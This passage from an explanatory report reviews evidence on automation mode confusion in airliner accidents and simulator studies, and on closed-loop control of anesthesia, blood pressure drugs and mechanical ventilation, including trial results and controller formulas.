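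Cox, who investigated the accident for the NTSB, found that many other 777 pilots did not understand this exception. The investigators asked four Asiana instructor captains what the autothrottle would do after a pilot pulled the levers back in flight level change mode. Two knew it would go into HOLD, one expected it to push the levers forward again, and one did not know. Boeing's manual was unclear on the point, and the airline's training slides left it out. A ground instructor had warned his class, which included the pilot flying, but that one warning evidently did not correct the pilot's understanding.

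The NTSB found that a go-around begun 11 seconds before impact would probably have succeeded. HOLD appeared 66 seconds before that deadline and the speed fell below its target about 24 seconds before it, so a pilot who noticed and understood HOLD would have had nearly three times as long to act as one who waited for the speed to drop. The crew added power 28 seconds after the speed fell below target, about four seconds too late.

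Cox finds it hard to understand why nobody acted in those 28 seconds, when both the airspeed and a row of red lights beside the runway showed the problem. His colleague William Bramble, quoted in *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), points to the crew's expectations. They believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, so they focused on other tasks. Mode confusion can persist in this way because the mistaken belief removes the reason to check the instrument that would correct it.

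The Nagoya captain read the mode aloud, so a larger label would probably not have helped him. He needed to know what the stabilizer was doing and how to stop it. In San Francisco, by contrast, nobody noticed the label, and the pilot flying did not know the rule that had produced it. A more conspicuous HOLD might have made him look, but he would still have had to understand that HOLD meant no automatic speed control.

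### Pilots in simulators

Simulator studies can show whether ordinary crews make similar mistakes. In a study Sarter and Woods reported in 1994, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated flight containing situations that earlier surveys and incident reports had identified as confusing. The pilots could operate the flight management system in standard situations, but in unusual and time-critical ones they showed gaps in their understanding of the system and in their ability to track its modes. Sarter and Woods later ran a full-flight simulation of the more automated Airbus A320. Pilots still made mode errors and were surprised by the automation, and its greater independence seemed to create more situations in which they could intervene late or not at all.

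In a 1995 experiment that Rosenkrans summarizes, researchers tested uncommanded mode changes by switching the vertical mode without any action by the pilot. The display showed each change as usual, but 11 of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from their intended flight path. Because the sample is small, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62 percent to almost 100 percent, even if the 12 pilots were a random sample of their colleagues.

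A pilot can miss a mode change by not looking at the display or by looking without understanding it, and eye tracking helps distinguish the two. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight with difficult automation events. The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than the mode displays. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed automatic changes, similar to what happened at San Francisco. In other cases, similar to Nagoya, they looked at a new mode but did not work out how it would affect the aircraft's behavior.

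The most widely quoted figure comes from Boorman and Mumaw at Boeing, who wrote in 2004 that 30 to 40 percent of changes on the mode line go undetected, even though a green box highlights them. Rosenkrans quotes the figure without giving the number of pilots, the task or how Boeing decided that a pilot had detected a change. The figure agrees with the eye-tracking results, but without those details it is weak evidence on its own.

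It is also a rate of missed mode changes, not of mode confusion. At Boeing's rate, a pilot on a flight with 20 mode changes would miss six to eight of them. But the pilot will have requested or expected many of these, such as leveling off at a selected altitude, and will have the right mode in mind without reading the label. The dangerous misses are those of unexpected changes, which also seem to be the easiest to miss. The NTSB, quoted in *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), considered it unsurprising that the Asiana crew overlooked HOLD, because earlier research had shown that pilots often miss mode changes, especially unexpected ones.

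### Confusion on ordinary flights

Surveys suggest that automation surprises are common outside the simulator. Spencer (2000), in *Cockpit Automation and Mode Confusion*, describes a survey of 168 pilots of highly automated airliners, more than 80 percent of whom had experienced an automation surprise. About 39 percent of those pilots never found out why. The result is weak evidence of how often surprises happen, because one in a long career would be enough for a yes, and pilots can report only the surprises they noticed.

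Observers can record errors that pilots would not report. Spencer also describes audits of 184 crews at three airlines in 1997 and 1998, in which 68 percent of the crews made at least one error. Automation was the largest category, with 31 percent of errors. Most of the automation errors were failures to verify settings, and 21 percent of them seem to have been wrong switch or mode selections. If so, wrong selections made up about 7 percent of all errors. Eighty-five percent of errors had no consequences, and 12 percent put the aircraft in a state the crew did not want, most often at the wrong altitude.

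Two voluntary pilot reports from 2007 describe mode changes that the crews did not catch themselves. In one from December, collected by Rosenkrans, a Boeing 737 was turning to an assigned heading when it hit turbulence from another aircraft. The automation left the mode that would have stopped the turn at that heading, and neither pilot noticed. They went about 70 degrees off course before an air traffic controller corrected them. In the other report, a first officer cleaning the control panel of a DC-9 with a wet wipe knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold, and the aircraft drifted up about 300 feet before an altitude alarm sounded.

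### What the evidence can and can't show

Accidents are selected cases, because investigators reconstruct crashes in great detail but give less attention to the flights, probably many, on which a pilot held the same false belief and landed safely. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that an NTSB board member said other operators had told him the 777's hold mode was poorly understood. Cox replied that all Boeing widebodies had used the same logic since the early 1980s. A misunderstanding can evidently persist for decades in a fleet that rarely crashes, because it usually takes an unusual combination of events for it to cause an accident.

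The accidents also had other causes. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists the badly managed descent, weak monitoring of airspeed and late go-around alongside the loss of automatic speed control, with fatigue and poor supervision as contributing factors. If the crew had known the autothrottle was in HOLD, they might still have flown a poor approach, but they would have had a reason to watch the speed. Some well-known automation accidents mainly involved problems other than mode confusion, such as an autopilot that disconnected when its speed readings failed (Air France 447) or a system that acted on a false sensor reading (the 737 MAX).

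The simulator studies compare pilots under controlled conditions, but with 12 or 20 participants and in scenarios full of events chosen to cause trouble. They are good evidence that experienced pilots can lose track of modes, and for more than one reason, but they can't reliably show how often this happens per flight. Mode confusion appears in the accidents, the experiments and the audits, which is more persuasive evidence of the problem than any one of their percentages.

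Cockpits have changed since most of these figures were collected, and the experiments date from about 1994 to 2007. After Nagoya, French authorities made the autopilot modification mandatory, so a conflict over the stabilizer should no longer develop in the same way on those aircraft. US certification rules for flight guidance systems changed in 2006, and Rosenkrans describes Boeing researchers' plans for a design with only seven modes. A rate measured on a 747-400 may therefore be too high or too low for a newer aircraft.

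But newer rules don't guarantee that pilots will notice a mode change. The guidance accompanying the 2006 rules recommends drawing attention to certain mode changes, for example with a flashing box for about 10 seconds. The 777 at San Francisco already put a box around HOLD for that long, and three pilots missed it.

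## Closed-loop anesthesia and blood pressure control

Most of the evidence on machines that adjust anesthetics and blood pressure drugs comes from randomized trials, not accident reports. In a typical trial, a controller doses some patients, clinicians dose the others by hand, and researchers compare how long each group stays within a target range. The controllers usually keep patients in range longer, but it is less clear that those patients recover better. Few trials record how often clinicians had to step in or how quickly they did.

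### Around the loop

Most anesthesia trials measure brain activity with the bispectral index (BIS), using electrodes on the forehead. The scale runs from 0 (no activity in the brain's cortex) to 100 (fully awake). *A Review of Modern Control Strategies for Clinical Evaluation of Propofol Anesthesia* (Ilyas, Butt and colleagues, 2017) gives 40 to 60 as the usual range for surgery.

The electrodes pick up signals from muscles and nearby equipment as well as brain waves. Filtering software discards impossible readings and averages the rest, which removes noise but makes the index lag behind changes in the patient. Felippe and colleagues list two threats to a signal besides delay: artifact, such as a spike when the patient moves, and drift, a slow error that can leave the chart looking steady while the patient gets too much or too little drug. Software can often reject a spike because it looks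 wrong, but drift is harder to detect because each reading is plausible.

The controller turns the filtered index into a command for the pump, either an infusion rate or a target concentration from which the pump's software calculates the rate. Clinicians often use such pumps without a controller and set the target concentration themselves, which is called target-controlled infusion. This is an open loop, because the index affects the dose only if the clinician changes the target. The pump relies on a mathematical model of how the drug spreads through the body. According to *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models*, all these models are imperfect, and the way a patient's body distributes and breaks down a drug can change significantly over short periods. A closed loop can correct some of the resulting error because it responds to the drug's effect.

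The patient is the slowest part of the loop. Propofol enters the blood, spreads into muscle and fat, and acts in the brain. In the model that Ilyas and colleagues describe, the brain concentration Ce follows the blood concentration Cp:

dCe/dt = ke0 × (Cp − Ce)

If ke0 were 0.35 per minute and the blood concentration held steady, the gap between the blood and brain concentrations would halve about every two minutes. The index falls along an S-shaped curve as the brain concentration rises, so an extra dose has a large effect in the middle of the curve and little at either end.

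### The PID formula

A simple controller described in the review by Felippe and colleagues shows why engineers use more than one term. It set a phenylephrine infusion at 3 × (10 − error) milliliters per hour, limited to between 0 and 60, where the error was the percentage by which blood pressure exceeded baseline. At baseline, the patient received 30 milliliters per hour. But a patient who needed 45 to stay at baseline would get that rate only when the pressure was 5 percent too low, so the controller would never bring that patient's pressure fully back to baseline.

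A PID controller corrects this by adding up past error. For propofol, the error e is the index minus its target, because a high index calls for more drug, and the output u is

u(t) = Kp e(t) + Ki ∫ e(τ) dτ + Kd de(t)/dt

with the integral running from the start of control to the present. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the accumulated error and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. The gains Kp, Ki and Kd set how strongly each term counts.

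Suppose the imaginary pump has a target of 50 and proportional, integral and derivative gains of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.2, and delivers propofol in milligrams per kilogram per hour. When the surgeon cuts, the index is 60 and rising by 5 points a minute. The accumulated error is 200 point-minutes, mostly from the first minutes, when the patient was still awake. The proportional term contributes 1, the integral term 4 and the derivative term 1, for a rate of 6. Once the index settles at 50, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, and the integral term supplies the maintenance rate of a little over 4. The integral term can build up too far while the pump is at its limit, a fault called windup.

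The derivative term lets the controller respond early but amplifies noise. If a stray signal raised the index by 3 points between readings five seconds apart, the apparent slope would be 36 points a minute. The derivative term would then add 7.2 to the rate, more than the other two terms together.

Delay causes a different problem. If the drug takes two minutes to work, the controller keeps adding more for two minutes after its first response because the error remains. The index then falls below the target, the controller cuts the dose too late, and the cycle may repeat. Felippe and colleagues warn that a controller that is safe with one monitor and pump may be unsafe with a combination that has longer delays.

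Anesthesiologists usually combine propofol with remifentanil, a short-acting opioid, so a controller may have to set doses of two drugs using one index. Many systems keep the drugs in a fixed ratio. *MPC for tracking for anesthesia dynamics* (2025) proposes a controller that does not fix the ratio. It uses model predictive control, in which software predicts the effects of possible doses from a model of the patient and chooses among them. Clinicians have tested other model predictive controllers on patients.

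### Scoring a controller

Researchers score controllers by performance error, the percentage by which a reading differs from the target:

performance error = 100 × (reading − target) / target

The median performance error (MDPE) shows whether readings tend to be too high or too low. The median absolute performance error (MDAPE) shows the size of a typical error, regardless of direction. Wobble is the median distance between the individual errors and the MDPE, so it shows how much the readings swing. The table gives an example with five readings and a target of 50.

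| Reading | Performance error | Absolute error | Distance from MDPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | −10% | 10% | 30% |
| 55 | +10% | 10% | 10% |
| 60 | +20% | 20% | 0% |
| 60 | +20% | 20% | 0% |
| 65 | +30% | 30% | 10% |
| **Median** | **20% (MDPE)** | **20% (MDAPE)** | **10% (wobble)** |

If the 65 were 95, the reading of a patient who is almost fully awake, the MDPE, MDAPE and wobble would all stay the same. So would the share of readings between 40 and 60, which is four out of five in both cases. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) used a global score as the main outcome of a trial with 180 patients. This score divides the sum of MDAPE and wobble by the share of time in range, so it would not change either. Medians suit noisy data because a few bad readings hardly affect them, but for the same reason they can hide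 a brief and dangerous lapse.

### Trials of anesthetic controllers

Felippe also led the meta-analysis of 17 anesthesia trials, with 1,898 patients, that Eichhorn summarizes. Patients with a closed loop spent 17.6 percent more time within 10 points of the BIS target than patients whose clinicians adjusted the drugs by hand. This probably means percentage points, in which case the difference is about 21 minutes of a two-hour operation. The gain came from avoiding overly deep anesthesia. Time with a BIS below 40 fell by 17.2 percent, according to Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?*, while time above 60 did not differ. Clinicians removed breathing tubes sooner in the closed-loop groups, although those patients had not received less propofol.

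An earlier meta-analysis, *Clinical Performance and Safety of Closed-Loop Systems* (2017), estimated the gain in anesthesia trials at between 11.7 and 23.1 percent, so the estimate has changed little in nine years. But its trials varied widely, and an average over different controllers may not predict how a particular one will perform.

A more basic problem is that BIS is both the controller's input and the measure of its success. If the monitor shows 50 for a patient who is too lightly anesthetized, the controller will hold the reading at 50 and the researchers will count that time as good control. An anesthesiologist who sees the patient move may deliberately deepen the anesthesia, and the researchers will count that as poor control if BIS leaves the target range.

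Medical Dialogues also reports no increase in the risk of awareness, meaning that a patient is conscious during surgery, but time above 60 does not measure how many patients were conscious. Surveys cited by Ilyas and colleagues put awareness at 0.2 to 1.6 percent of patients. At those rates, there would be 4 to 30 cases among 1,898 patients, probably too few to reveal a modest difference between the groups.

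Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues (2023), in *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, automated the delivery of three drugs at once. They randomized 123 patients at five Japanese hospitals to automatic or manual control. Three dropped out before surgery, leaving 60 in each group. Sedation, pain control and muscle relaxation were all adequate for 87.2 percent of surgery in the automatic group and 65.2 percent in the manual group.

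Most of that 22-point difference came from muscle relaxation, which was adequate 90.8 percent of the time with the machine and 72.3 percent without it. The researchers counted relaxation as adequate only if the muscle responded exactly once to four electrical pulses from a nerve monitor. Nagata and colleagues consider relaxation less important than sedation and pain control, and note that not every operation needs it throughout. For sedation and pain control together, the figures were 96.1 and 89.9 percent, a gap of about 6 points.

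The Japanese controller is classical, although it adapts to the patient. It fits a curve to the patient's own drug concentrations and BIS readings, then calculates the propofol concentration that should produce a BIS of 45. When the BIS signal is poor, it gradually raises the propofol target, which protects against awakening but may deepen anesthesia unnecessarily. An anesthesiologist who expects the dose to freeze, as in the imaginary pump's HOLD, would be wrong. The system also reacts to surgery only after the patient does, whereas an anesthesiologist can ask the surgeon what is about to happen.

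Pain control is difficult to automate because no monitor of pain is in wide use. The Japanese system bases the remifentanil dose on how much the opioid reduces the need for propofol. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* (Hureau, Caillau and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule-based controller that instead used an index based on variations in heart rate. It raised the dose when the index suggested a response to pain and stopped the infusion if systolic pressure fell below 80 mmHg. In a trial of 52 burn patients in Lille, France, the controller changed the dose a median of 57 times per operation, compared with 7 for clinicians, and used 18 percent less remifentanil. Hureau and colleagues suspect that a reduction of that size may not matter clinically.

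Among trial patients who had at least one episode of abnormal heart rate or blood pressure, the 12 in the automatic group spent a median of 4.2 percent of the time in that state, compared with 19.4 percent for the 8 in the manual group. The machine seems to have shortened episodes, but the trial does not show that it prevented them.

### Trials of blood pressure controllers

Trials of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, show larger improvements but included far fewer patients. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026) found six trials with 215 patients, excluding cesarean deliveries, in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*. In the five trials that reported time in the target pressure range, closed-loop patients spent 34 percentage points more time in that range and 18 points less time with low pressure.

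The confidence intervals run from 20 to 47 points for time at target and from 8 to 29 for low pressure, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. In one trial the system controlled fluids as well as the vasopressor, and the postoperative and intensive care trials in the pooled result lasted only two to four hours. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues describe the pooled evidence as entirely perioperative, but their table includes a trial of 18 patients with severe brain injuries in intensive care.

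Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann (2024), in *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, estimated a smaller effect of 14.9 points less time outside the target range with norepinephrine. Both analyses found that controllers hold pressure better, but they drew on different trials, and the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

The best results in the review by Felippe and colleagues come from PID controllers that received blood pressure readings from a catheter in an artery. Patients had low pressure less than 2 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 26 percent under manual control. Simpler controllers mostly relied on cuffs, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the PID formula from that of the better signal. A loop with an arm cuff gets no readings between inflations, when pressure may fall and recover.

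### When a more elaborate controller did worse

Spinal anesthesia for a cesarean delivery often lowers the mother's blood pressure. Anesthesiologists in Singapore built a rule-based system called DIVA that measures pressure continuously with a finger cuff. When systolic pressure falls below baseline, DIVA injects phenylephrine, or ephedrine if the heart rate is also low.

An advanced version, ADIVA, added three rules. It began giving small doses while pressure was still up to 10 percent above baseline, and it gave larger doses when pressure was below 80 percent of baseline. It also injected quickly if pressure had been falling over the previous ten seconds and slowly if it had been rising. *Evaluating an advanced double intravenous vasopressor automated system to treat hypotension* (Tan, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two systems in 94 women.

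| Measure | DIVA | ADIVA |
|---|---|---|
| MDAPE | 9.5% | 13.1% |
| Wobble | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| Readings below 80% of baseline | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| Women with at least one such reading | 83% | 78% |
| Median phenylephrine dose | 150 micrograms | 100 micrograms |

The small difference in the number of women with low pressure could easily be due to chance. The other differences were statistically significant, and all but the smaller drug dose favored the simpler system. Felippe and colleagues conclude that ADIVA reacted to noise in the finger-cuff signal as if it were a trend. This is plausible, because ten seconds is a short time to estimate a slope. But ADIVA differed from DIVA in three ways, and the trial can't show which one caused the worse results. Tan and colleagues suspect the early doses as well as the rapid injections. Simple overdosing is an unlikely explanation, since the ADIVA group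 received less phenylephrine.

Tan and colleagues also report a higher umbilical artery pH with ADIVA, which would normally be a good sign for the baby. But the averages, 6.9 and 5.8, are implausibly low for babies who scored 8 or 9 out of 10 on the Apgar check of newborn health, so the pH result is probably a data error.

ADIVA's extra rules also make the machine harder to follow from the bedside. The same pressure reading can produce a fast injection one time and a slow one the next, depending on a slope that the anesthesiologist would have to estimate from the screen.

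Continuous readings in the trial detected low pressure at some point in 81 percent of women across both groups, compared with almost 40 percent in an earlier DIVA trial that took readings once a minute. Tan and colleagues think the more frequent readings may explain the increase, because they catch brief drops that would otherwise go unrecorded.

### Failures of the signal and the connection

Vasopressors narrow blood vessels, including those in the finger, so a finger cuff may lose accuracy when the controller is giving the most drug. A catheter in an artery avoids this problem, but staff have to set its pressure sensor level with the heart. If the sensor slips and reads 10 millimeters of mercury too high, a controller with a target of 75 will hold the displayed pressure at 75 and the patient's actual pressure at 65. The screen will show excellent control, and the MDAPE will be close to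 zero.

Muscle monitors can also pick up noise. Nagata and colleagues attribute much of their system's imprecise control of muscle relaxation to the surgeon's movements and to interference from the electric scalpel. Their muscle monitor, unlike their BIS monitor, had no software to remove such noise.

The controller can also calculate the right dose but fail to deliver it. Felippe and colleagues cite two studies in which communication between the controller and the pump failed, so dose changes arrived late or not at all. A clinician who reads only the controller's screen might believe the patient is receiving a dose that the pump has not delivered.

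### Better numbers and better outcomes

Too much anesthetic might affect an older patient's thinking after surgery, so better control of BIS could in principle protect it. Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues tested this in 90 patients aged 60 or older in Brussels (*Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery*, 2020). Separate controllers managed anesthesia, fluids and ventilation. The anesthesia controller used PID control. It changed only remifentanil when BIS moved slightly, and changed propofol too when BIS moved further.

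A week after surgery, the median score on a 30-point cognitive test had fallen by one point in the manual group and had not changed in the closed-loop group. The difference was statistically significant in the planned analysis (P = 0.033) but not in a later analysis that adjusted for each patient's score before surgery. The adjusted difference was 0.7 points, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 1.6. Other cognitive tests showed no difference between the groups, and Joosten and colleagues doubt that patients would notice a one-point change in daily life.

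Even if the difference is real, the trial can't show that better control of BIS caused it, because the three controllers worked at the same time and different anesthesiologists treated the two groups. Time spent below 40 correlated with a loss of points, but the correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in scores.

A larger trial, *Postoperative Neurocognitive Disorders After Closed-Loop Versus Manual Target Controlled-Infusion* (2021), automated only propofol and remifentanil, in 204 patients over 50. The closed loop again kept BIS in range longer, for a median of 84 percent of the time versus 74 percent with manual control. Cognitive disorders occurred after surgery in 13 percent of closed-loop patients and 16 percent of manual patients. The relative risk was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.57, so the closed loop could greatly reduce the risk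 or considerably increase it.

Evidence of faster recovery is also weak. Spataru and colleagues found that patients recovered 1.3 minutes sooner after closed-loop propofol, but rated the certainty of most of their results as low or very low. In the Japanese trial, patients woke after an average of 9.4 minutes with the machine and 8.4 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

For blood pressure, Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues found no significant difference in adverse events or time in intensive care. The relative risk of a major adverse event was 0.73, with an interval from 0.15 to 3.44, so the trials could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. Time at low pressure is a surrogate for the outcomes patients care about. Long periods of low pressure are associated with organ injury, but sicker patients are more prone to both, and raising the pressure may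 not remove the risk. There is good evidence that the controllers keep blood pressure closer to target, but it remains unproven that they benefit patients.

### Learned controllers

The controllers in the trials described so far were classical. Most used PID or rules written by engineers, and one of the blood pressure trials used fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp thresholds with degrees such as "slightly low."

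Developers hope machine learning will help with patients who respond unusually and with combinations of drugs. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control* (2025), software agents learn by trial and error to coordinate the doses of several anesthetics. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* describes a learned propofol controller that, in simulation, kept BIS between 40 and 60 for longer than a PID controller did and used less propofol. Another design, which restricts the learned policy, gave doses closer to those clinicians choose.

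A simulated patient is usually a set of equations like those above for brain and blood concentrations. A learned controller may perform very well on these equations but badly on a patient they describe poorly. Simulations also leave out loose electrodes and interference from electric scalpels unless a programmer adds them. The registered endoscopy trial comparing a learned system with clinicians should therefore be more informative than another simulation in which a learned controller outperforms PID, especially if the trial records what happens when the signal fails.

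### What the trials seldom count

When a clinician overrides a controller or switches it off, researchers learn where it reached its limits and whether a person noticed in time. Felippe and colleagues want every trial to report how often this happens, why, and how long staff take to respond to an alarm. They found that researchers often describe these events and responses without measuring them, but a few counts are available.

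| Trial | Interventions in the automatic group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| On–off phenylephrine controller, described by Felippe and colleagues | Interrupted in 7 of 60 patients | Monitoring failures, mostly from shivering |
| Joosten and colleagues | Upper dose limit overridden in 9 of 45 patients for propofol and 13 for remifentanil | To keep BIS between 40 and 60 |
| Hureau and colleagues | Automatic mode switched off in 9 of 26 patients | To give an extra dose of remifentanil |
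| Nagata and colleagues | Stopped in 1 of 60 patients | Not given |

These rates are not comparable, because the controller keeps running when a dose limit is raised but not when the anesthetist switches to manual. But they show that interventions can be common even in trials that report no safety problems. In Lille, anesthetists switched off automatic mode 13 times in 26 operations because patients were reacting to surgery and the anesthetists judged that they needed more opioid than the controller was giving. Each time, the anesthetists had to remember to switch it back on. One who forgot would expect the pump to respond to the next painful stimulus while it was still in manual mode, which is the same mode error as in the example of the imaginary propofol pump.

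None of the counts comes with a response time. Hureau and colleagues planned to record how long each interruption lasted, but their article reports only how many there were and why. Joosten and colleagues stored data from the BIS monitor and the pumps every five seconds, so they could presumably have calculated how long BIS was out of range before each override. That figure would still not include the time a clinician needs to notice a failed sensor, because a stale or drifting BIS value may stay in range.

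The supervision in these trials was also unusually good. Three specialists in the system ran every closed-loop case in Brussels, an investigator watched each patient in Singapore, and an engineer stood by in Lille in case the software failed. The Japanese protocol required an anesthesiologist to monitor the patient continually. People who know they are testing a machine are unlikely to become complacent about it within a single operation, so the trials provide little evidence about how well a tired anesthesiologist would supervise a pump after using it without trouble for two years.

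Some developers expect anesthetists to supervise each patient less closely. *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* lists among the benefits of closed loops that one anesthetist could supervise several operations at once from a control room. If a problem arose, that anesthetist would have to notice it, identify the patient and pump involved, and get help to the right operating room. The trials did not measure how long any of these steps would take.

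## Closed-loop mechanical ventilation

A ventilator's controller can run for days, from soon after staff insert a patient's breathing tube until they remove it. Unlike closed-loop anesthesia, closed-loop ventilation has been tested in a large trial whose main outcome matters to patients. The analysis of that trial, ACTiVE, included 1,201 intensive care patients, nearly two-thirds as many as all 17 trials in the anesthesia meta-analysis combined. Patients on the automatic system did not have more days alive and off the ventilator than patients whose ventilators skilled staff adjusted by hand.

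### What a ventilator has to set

A ventilator needs four main settings. The size of each breath (tidal volume) and the breathing rate determine how much air moves in and out per minute, and so how much carbon dioxide the patient gets rid of. The other two mainly affect how much oxygen reaches the blood. They are the share of oxygen in the delivered air and the pressure the ventilator maintains after each breath out to keep the lungs from collapsing (positive end-expiratory pressure, or PEEP).

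Poor ventilator settings can injure the lungs. In a trial from 2000 cited by van der Staay and Chatburn (2018) in *Advanced modes of mechanical ventilation and optimal targeting schemes*, patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, were less likely to die if they received breaths of about 6 rather than 12 milliliters per kilogram of ideal body weight, which is based on height and sex. The right settings also change as the patient does, but staff adjust them once an hour at best, according to the ACTiVE protocol (Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*).

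INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on ventilators made by the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, uses a classical controller that can adjust breath size, breathing rate, oxygen concentration and the pressure at the end of exhalation, breath by breath. An earlier mode, adaptive support ventilation (ASV), chose only breath size and rate. INTELLiVENT-ASV uses a flow sensor, a sensor for exhaled carbon dioxide and a pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen through the skin.

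Suppose a patient who is making no effort to breathe develops a fever and produces more carbon dioxide. When the exhaled level rises above its target range, the ventilator delivers more air per minute. If blood oxygen falls below its target range, the ventilator raises the oxygen concentration, the end-expiratory pressure or both. *Use of a fully closed-loop ventilation mode in long-term ventilated ICU patients* (Arnal, Garnero and colleagues, 2012) describes how, once the patient starts breathing, the ventilator adjusts the air per minute according to the patient's breathing rate instead of carbon dioxide. The ventilator makes this switch without a command, and the same rise in carbon dioxide can then have a different effect.

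### The breathing rate that needs least work

The patient's carbon dioxide level shows how much air they need per minute but not how to divide it into breaths. Small, fast breaths waste effort because part of each one, called the dead space, only fills the windpipe and other airways, where the blood takes up no oxygen. Large, slow breaths waste less air but take more work to stretch the lungs.

In 1950, the physiologist Arthur Otis and his colleagues proposed that the brain chooses the breathing rate that requires the least work. They added the power needed to stretch the lungs to the power needed to drive air through the airways, and looked for the rate at which the total was lowest. Jere Mead later simplified their equation by ignoring turbulence, which gives

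f = [−1 + √(1 + 4π² × RC × MVA / VD)] / (2π² × RC)

Here f is the number of breaths per minute, VD is the dead space, and MVA is the volume of air per minute that passes through the dead space to where gas is exchanged. RC is the time constant, the resistance of the airways multiplied by the compliance (stretchiness) of the lungs and chest. It measures how quickly the lungs fill and empty, and must be in minutes.

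If the airways had no resistance, the best rate would be MVA divided by VD, and each breath would be exactly twice the dead space. Resistance makes fast breathing take more work, so the best rate is lower and the breaths are larger. The table applies the formula to an imaginary patient with an ideal weight of 68 kilograms and a dead space of 150 milliliters, who needs 4.5 liters of air per minute beyond the dead space.

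| Time constant | Breaths per minute | Breath size | Per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds (stiff lungs) | 16.5 | 422 ml | 6.2 ml |
| 0.6 seconds | 13.1 | 494 ml | 7.3 ml |
| 1.2 seconds (stretchy lungs or narrowed airways) | 10.1 | 598 ml | 8.8 ml |

The breath in the last row is larger than the 6 to 8 milliliters per kilogram that doctors usually consider protective. *Adaptive mechanical ventilation with automated minimization of mechanical power* notes the same problem with ASV in real patients, especially those with more compliant lungs. Otis and Mead wanted to understand natural breathing, and the pattern easiest for a person's own muscles may not be the safest when a machine inflates the lungs. In 1991, Fleur Tehrani patented a ventilator scheme based on the formula, years before most of the research on the dangers of large breaths.

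Mead also calculated the breathing rate that requires the least muscle force, rather than the least work. For the patient in the middle row, that rate would be about 20 breaths a minute, with 379 milliliters per breath, or 5.6 milliliters per kilogram. Hamilton Medical's *Lowest work of breathing and lowest force of breathing in ASV®* explains that ASV now also accounts for force, which should favor smaller breaths.

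### What the clinician still chooses

Staff enter the patient's height and sex, set target ranges for carbon dioxide and oxygen, and select a lung or brain condition if one applies. *ACTiVE*, a review of the ACTiVE trial on the intensive care website The Bottom Line, lists these as the trial's usual targets.

| Condition | Exhaled carbon dioxide (mmHg) | Blood oxygen saturation | End pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
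| Normal lungs | 35–45 | 92–96% | Typically 5 cmH2O |
| ARDS | No separate target listed | 88–94% | Automatic, typically 8–16 cmH2O |
| Chronically high carbon dioxide | 45–55 | No separate target listed | Set by staff |
| Brain injury | About 35 | 95–99% | Set by staff |

An oxygen saturation of 90 percent is on target for a patient with ARDS, but the ventilator will give more oxygen if someone has selected the setting for normal lungs.

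Staff also have to check that exhaled carbon dioxide is a good guide to the level in the blood. In the protocol for a trial in heart surgery patients, *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, staff compare the two using a blood sample and shift the target if the values differ by 5 mmHg or more. Without that correction, the ventilator could keep the displayed value on target while the patient's blood level was too high.

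Air per minute, end pressure and oxygen each have their own controller. In *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation*, Botta, van Meenen and colleagues (2024) recorded whether each controller was automated, manual or frozen. These states resemble the imaginary pump's AUTO, MANUAL and HOLD. Three controllers with three states each would make 27 combinations, although some may never occur. A nurse caring for a patient with a brain injury has to remember that the ventilator is adjusting the oxygen but not the end pressure.

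The ventilator can also wean patients, which means reducing its support until they can breathe alone. If staff enable Quick Wean, the ventilator does this gradually and allows carbon dioxide levels up to 5 mmHg higher than before. It can then start a spontaneous breathing trial, a test of about 30 minutes with minimal support, and restore the earlier settings if the patient struggles. Staff choose whether to allow automatic trials, set the criteria for starting and stopping them, and decide when to remove the breathing tube.

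### The ACTiVE trial

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), published online by JAMA in December 2025, compared the two approaches in adults at seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Between October 2020 and June 2025, the units enrolled patients who had been on a ventilator in the unit for less than an hour and whom staff expected to need it for more than a day. Half were assigned to INTELLiVENT-ASV, the automated closed-loop system. The others received conventional ventilation with protective breath sizes, and staff checked at least three times a day whether they were ready for less support.

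The investigators randomized 1,514 patients but had to exclude 313 for lack of written consent, which they could seek only after treatment had begun. They excluded similar numbers from the two groups, 150 and 163, so the exclusions probably did not bias the comparison much. Staff followed the assigned treatment closely, and the typical closed-loop patient spent 96 percent of ventilated hours in the assigned mode.

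The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days in the first 28 that a patient was alive and breathing without the ventilator. A patient who came off it for good after six days would score about 22. Anyone who died within the 28 days scored zero, even if they had come off the ventilator earlier.

| Outcome | Closed-loop (602 patients) | Conventional (599 patients) |
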